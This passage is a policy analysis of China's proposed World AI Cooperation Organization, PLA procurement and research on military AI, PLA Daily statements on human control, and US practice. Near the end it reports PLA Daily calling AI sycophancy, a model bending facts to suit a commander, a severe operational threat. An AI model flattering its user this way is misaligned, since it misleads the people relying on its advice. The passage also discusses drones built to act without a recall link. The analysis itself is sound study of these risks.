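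Other observers see WAICO mainly as a way for China to gain influence. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, says it operates outside the UN system and reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. According to TNW, analysts describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race, and the word "portrays" suggests some doubt.

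The suspicion that China will dominate is reasonable, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it, and has far more advanced AI than any other member. But "bloc" is too strong a word for the current members. Vietnam and Brunei have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's, and Indonesia has repeatedly confronted Chinese ships near its Natuna islands. Brazil and Indonesia also do a great deal of business with the United States. Governments like these can accept Chinese training without accepting Chinese leadership on other matters, and they would probably resist an attempt to turn WAICO into an alliance.

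China could settle much of the argument by formally linking WAICO to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also an independent organisation, but it reports every year to the General Assembly under a 1957 agreement with the UN. A similar agreement for WAICO would require its members to explain their work to the governments that stayed out. Neither Wang nor Lin mentioned such an agreement in their answers of 17 July.

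### Whether WAICO could carry a military guardrail

The purposes in the ministry's summary do not exclude military AI, whereas the General Assembly excluded it from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The phrase "global governance on artificial intelligence" could cover a targeting program as well as a hospital one. If the treaty's operative articles are equally general, WAICO's members could at least discuss military AI without amending the treaty. They could also issue a political declaration, as governments did at the summits in The Hague and Seoul.

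The World AI Cooperation Organization would be a poor place to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. The United States is not a member, and China would be very unlikely to accept limits that did not apply to American forces. Among the members, Brazil, Pakistan and Kazakhstan have supported negotiations that Russia and Belarus oppose. Moving the talks to Shanghai would leave out most of the governments that want a treaty, and Russia would still object.

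China would also have difficulty justifying writing military rules in WAICO, which has 38 members, after insisting for years that this work belongs at the UN. Other governments could repeat China's own complaint about "small circles". WAICO is open to any willing government, but so was the American declaration on responsible military AI.

A narrower pledge on nuclear weapons would suit WAICO's members better, since China, Russia and Pakistan are all nuclear-armed. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Russia and Pakistan made the same promise, it would reduce one danger in two tense regions. They could do this without WAICO, but a meeting in Shanghai would give China an opportunity to ask them.

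WAICO's ordinary work may create a military problem. Several members, including Russia, Sudan and Iran, are fighting wars or have recently fought them. Training and open-source software intended for civilian ministries could reach their armed forces, and this would break no rule unless the treaty or a later decision prohibits it.

The atomic energy agency's founders faced the same difficulty with nuclear technology and addressed it in the statute. The agency must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose, and its inspectors check compliance. WAICO's members could attach a similar condition to the help they provide. This condition would be much harder to enforce, because nobody can inspect every copy of a program, and it would not affect weapons that members developed themselves. But China could propose this guardrail on military use in an organisation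 it founded, without needing Washington's agreement.

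## How China's own military uses AI

China's forces would also have to follow any guardrails that governments agreed on for military AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI that finds targets, advises commanders and directs groups of drones, and it has asked companies for thousands of AI products. Most public evidence is about what the PLA has requested, researched or paraded. Outsiders know much less about which systems its units use or how well they work.

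### What the PLA expects from AI

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the PLA in three stages. The first, mechanisation, means acquiring modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. The second connects them through networks. The third, "intelligentization", means using AI to analyse the resulting data and act on it faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA plans to paralyse enemy forces by striking the sensors, communications and command posts they depend on, and that it hopes AI will help find these weak points.

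Fast analysis is especially valuable at sea. A warship travelling at 30 knots is 30 nautical miles away an hour after a satellite photographs it. If software can match the photograph with radar and radio signals within a minute, the ship has moved only half a nautical mile and a missile has a much better chance of hitting it. Drone swarms need AI because one person cannot steer dozens of drones. Software has to divide up the work and adjust when the enemy shoots some down.

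China also hopes that AI will compensate for its officers' weaknesses. The country last fought a major war in 1979, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) describes detailed simulations and algorithmic war planning as China's substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA distrusts its own officers and sees decision-support systems as a remedy. Using the systems this way would make human control harder in practice, because an officer whose superiors doubt his judgment will hesitate to overrule the software they gave him.

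### What the PLA asks companies to build

The most detailed evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found these in a larger set of procurement documents using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

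The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, recognise camouflaged people, identify submarines from sonar, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. It also requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, identifying and tracking targets, the steps before anyone chooses a weapon and fires. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not affect most of this work, but a rule on decision-support systems would affect much of it.

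These requests show what the PLA wanted but not whether it received it. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. They saw no classified documents and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. They also withheld references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

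Contracts are somewhat better evidence, because a company has at least agreed to supply something. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. It identified 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which had won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Companies without traditional ties to the defence industry won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two categories of supplier, although CSET judges that state-owned firms still lead. Two thirds of these nontraditional suppliers were founded after 2010, and many advertise products for both civilian and military customers. Inspectors would therefore have to examine ordinary software companies as well as arms factories, which would make any agreement hard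 to police.

### Chinese models and drones in military projects

A Reuters report from October 2025, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), describes a November 2024 PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. Chinese state media have shown the PLA using armed Unitree robot dogs in drills, but the pictures don't establish that the robots choose what to shoot.

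The same Reuters investigation found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NewsX. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that its partner, the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, had seen. In April 2026, CSET analysts wrote in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA was "actively adopting" commercial language models. They also relied on procurement documents, which are better evidence that the PLA is seeking these models than that it is adopting them.

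IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes purchasing records that two US House committees published in November. In a July notice, the PLA sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a training site for cyber operations. In January it had sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The committees, whose Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

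Research on drones bears more directly on human control. Baptista (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation for the Reuters report *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Small models matter to armed forces because they can run on a drone without a connection to a data centre. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support targeting decisions even when communications were cut, according to MyJoyOnline, which carried the Reuters report. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

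A drone that keeps working without communications is useful against an enemy who jams radio signals, but its operator cannot call it back by radio. If it could also fire without approval, it would resemble the munition without an abort link that China's five-feature ban does not cover. The papers do not show that the PLA has built such a drone, because supporting a targeting decision is different from making it and a simulation is not a weapon in service.

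At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The display did not reveal how autonomous these systems were.

### The Pentagon's assessment

The US Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (December 2025), judges that China is accelerating its development of military AI and is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames. The report mostly covers 2024. The US government draws on intelligence that academics do not have, but it is also China's main military rival, and the Pentagon has an interest in describing a serious threat because Congress sets its budget.

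The Pentagon report's judgments on language models are cautious, describing what the PLA could do with the models more than what it has done. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the report says that Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, and that such models are useful for coding in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. It adds that China's links between companies and the army give the PLA "an opportunity" to use commercial advances.

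The Department of War also thinks China is probably moving towards the ability to launch a nuclear counterstrike before incoming missiles land. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a warning can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. The department does not claim that AI interprets those warnings. If China did use AI to interpret them, its 2024 statement on human control would not cover that use, and Chinese leaders would have perhaps 25 minutes to judge the warning.

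### What China says about human control

China has published general principles on human control but no detailed rule comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The PLA has not published any internal directive it may have on who must approve an autonomous weapon and what tests must come first. The fullest record of the PLA's position is therefore its newspaper, PLA Daily, which prints only officially authorised material.

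Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords, such as those stating that the commander decides or that humans bear final responsibility. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This was somewhat faster growth than for articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems, which rose from 967 to 2,513.

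Lim measures how often a phrase appears, which doesn't show what officers believe. He treats the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity. That distinction is fair, but even a firm commitment in a newspaper is weaker than a regulation, because engineers don't have to follow a newspaper article to pass a design review.

The PLA's idea of human control also leaves plenty of room for autonomy. On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily wrote that AI must remain a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). In the same article, PLA Daily favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", DT Next reports. A commander could follow that model and still let drones choose their own targets. Lim likewise finds that the paper allows commanders to delegate limited autonomy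 if they can intervene.

In November 2026, PLA Daily writers complained that drone warfare moves too quickly for China's chain of command, and cited Ukraine's Delta, a system that shares battlefield information with frontline units, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. If it does not, the PLA could accept slower decisions or leave more of them to software. The party may prefer software if it worries about disloyal officers, though it would then have to trust a system it cannot discipline as it does officers.

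### What PLA writers worry about

Chinese military writers discuss these dangers quite openly. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, January 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. Rong and Hu are from China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They doubt that humans could supervise something cleverer than themselves, and they insist that AI "must remain subject to human control".

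They also argue that AI weapons will deter an enemy much less if humans keep the authority to fire, but that giving it up means machines will decide who lives and dies. They fear that countries behind in the technology will rush immature weapons into battle, and that AI could favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence. They end by urging readers to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with AGI, which is a reason to keep developing military AI despite these risks.

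Other worries concern ordinary software. The US National Defense University published a review of more than 370 PLA Daily articles whose writers acknowledged malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by an enemy. In June 2026, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to operations, according to Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. Sycophancy is a model's habit of bending facts to suit its user. For example, a sycophantic model could reinforce a commander's existing belief that the enemy is about to attack.

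Lim found some 340 articles on the data used for military AI. One warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. But he found none that discussed what he considers the most serious problem, that decision-support systems will repeat the exaggerations in officers' reports on their units' readiness. Officers have good reason to exaggerate after watching their superiors disappear. In January 2026 China put two of its most experienced generals under investigation, which left Xi and one other member on a commission that normally has seven. Software that recognises ships in satellite images would be much less affected. If Lim is right, the advice China's top leaders receive in a crisis may be less reliable than the software that guides their missiles.

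### American practice

The United States also builds these systems, and its use of them in combat is better documented. Directive 3000.09, a public Pentagon policy updated in 2023, requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. American forces use a targeting program called the Maven Smart System. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that AI had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions. American forces have since used AI extensively in the war with Iran. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon began offering commercial language models to millions of its staff in December 2025. The United States has been more open than China about its rules, but a strict limit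 on targeting software would interfere with more known American operations than Chinese ones.

### Whether building military AI makes the call insincere

Two months after Wang's speeches, Xi told the PLA to adopt drones and AI more actively, according to the Ukrainian news site iPress. Critics can reasonably question guardrails proposed by a government that is buying the technology so eagerly. They have more reason for suspicion because the ban China has described would cover almost nothing the PLA wants to buy, and because limits on targeting software would now hurt the United States more than China.

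A government can build weapons and still sincerely want to limit them. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building nuclear missiles when they agreed to limit them in 1972. A government that wants limits on everyone has no reason to disarm alone while it waits. China's purchases are also consistent with Wang's words, since he never asked armies to give up AI. China would be buying AI now whether or not it was sincere, so the purchases are not evidence either way.

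The opposite inference starts from the harm a race does to both sides. Suppose China and the United States each score 3 if both limit a weapon and 1 if both build it, while a country that builds alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each scores higher by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would get under a limit that bound them equally. On these numbers, a country in a race has a real interest in mutual limits but will keep building until it gets them.

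The argument depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that each country can tell whether the other is cheating. Software is very hard to inspect, and without that assurance each would still be tempted to build while the other holds back. The second is that China thinks an unrestricted race would leave it worse off than a limit would. If it expects to overtake the United States in drones, it may want limits only where it is behind. Rong and Hu's article shows that some senior PLA thinkers see the dangers of a race, but not that China's leaders would give something up to avoid one.

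China's conduct on other weapons gives some reason for doubt. The US Department of War reports that China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024 and has refused most discussion of reducing nuclear risks, apart from affirming human control over nuclear use. This account comes from the other party to the dispute, and China blames US policy toward Taiwan for the suspension. Still, a government chiefly afraid of accidental war would have good reason to keep such talks going when relations are bad. Probasco and colleagues think binding agreements on decision-support systems are unlikely but recommend talks anyway because these could produce shared technical standards.

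Better evidence of China's sincerity would be steps that only a sincere government would take. China could propose a limit on something the PLA is known to want, such as drones that select targets after losing contact with their operators. It could publish its procedure for approving autonomous weapons, including who can reject one. It could also invite foreign observers to a test in which an operator stops a swarm in mid-attack. The observers could not be sure that the PLA would use the same software in wartime, but the test would reveal something the PLA would rather keep secret.

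If the United States offered to accept a limit on equal terms and China refused, the argument that China builds military AI only because the United States does would be much weaker. So far Washington has made no such offer on autonomous weapons, so China's willingness is untested. It would also count against China if the PLA fielded a weapon that nobody could suspend, because that would break the standard for acceptable weapons that China set in 2022.

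PLA procurement notices may provide the earliest sign of whether China's leaders meant what Wang said. If they did, future requests for drones and targeting software should start specifying abort links, records of each decision and a point at which a person must approve the attack. Researchers could compare new notices with those from 2023 and 2024, if the PLA keeps publishing them.
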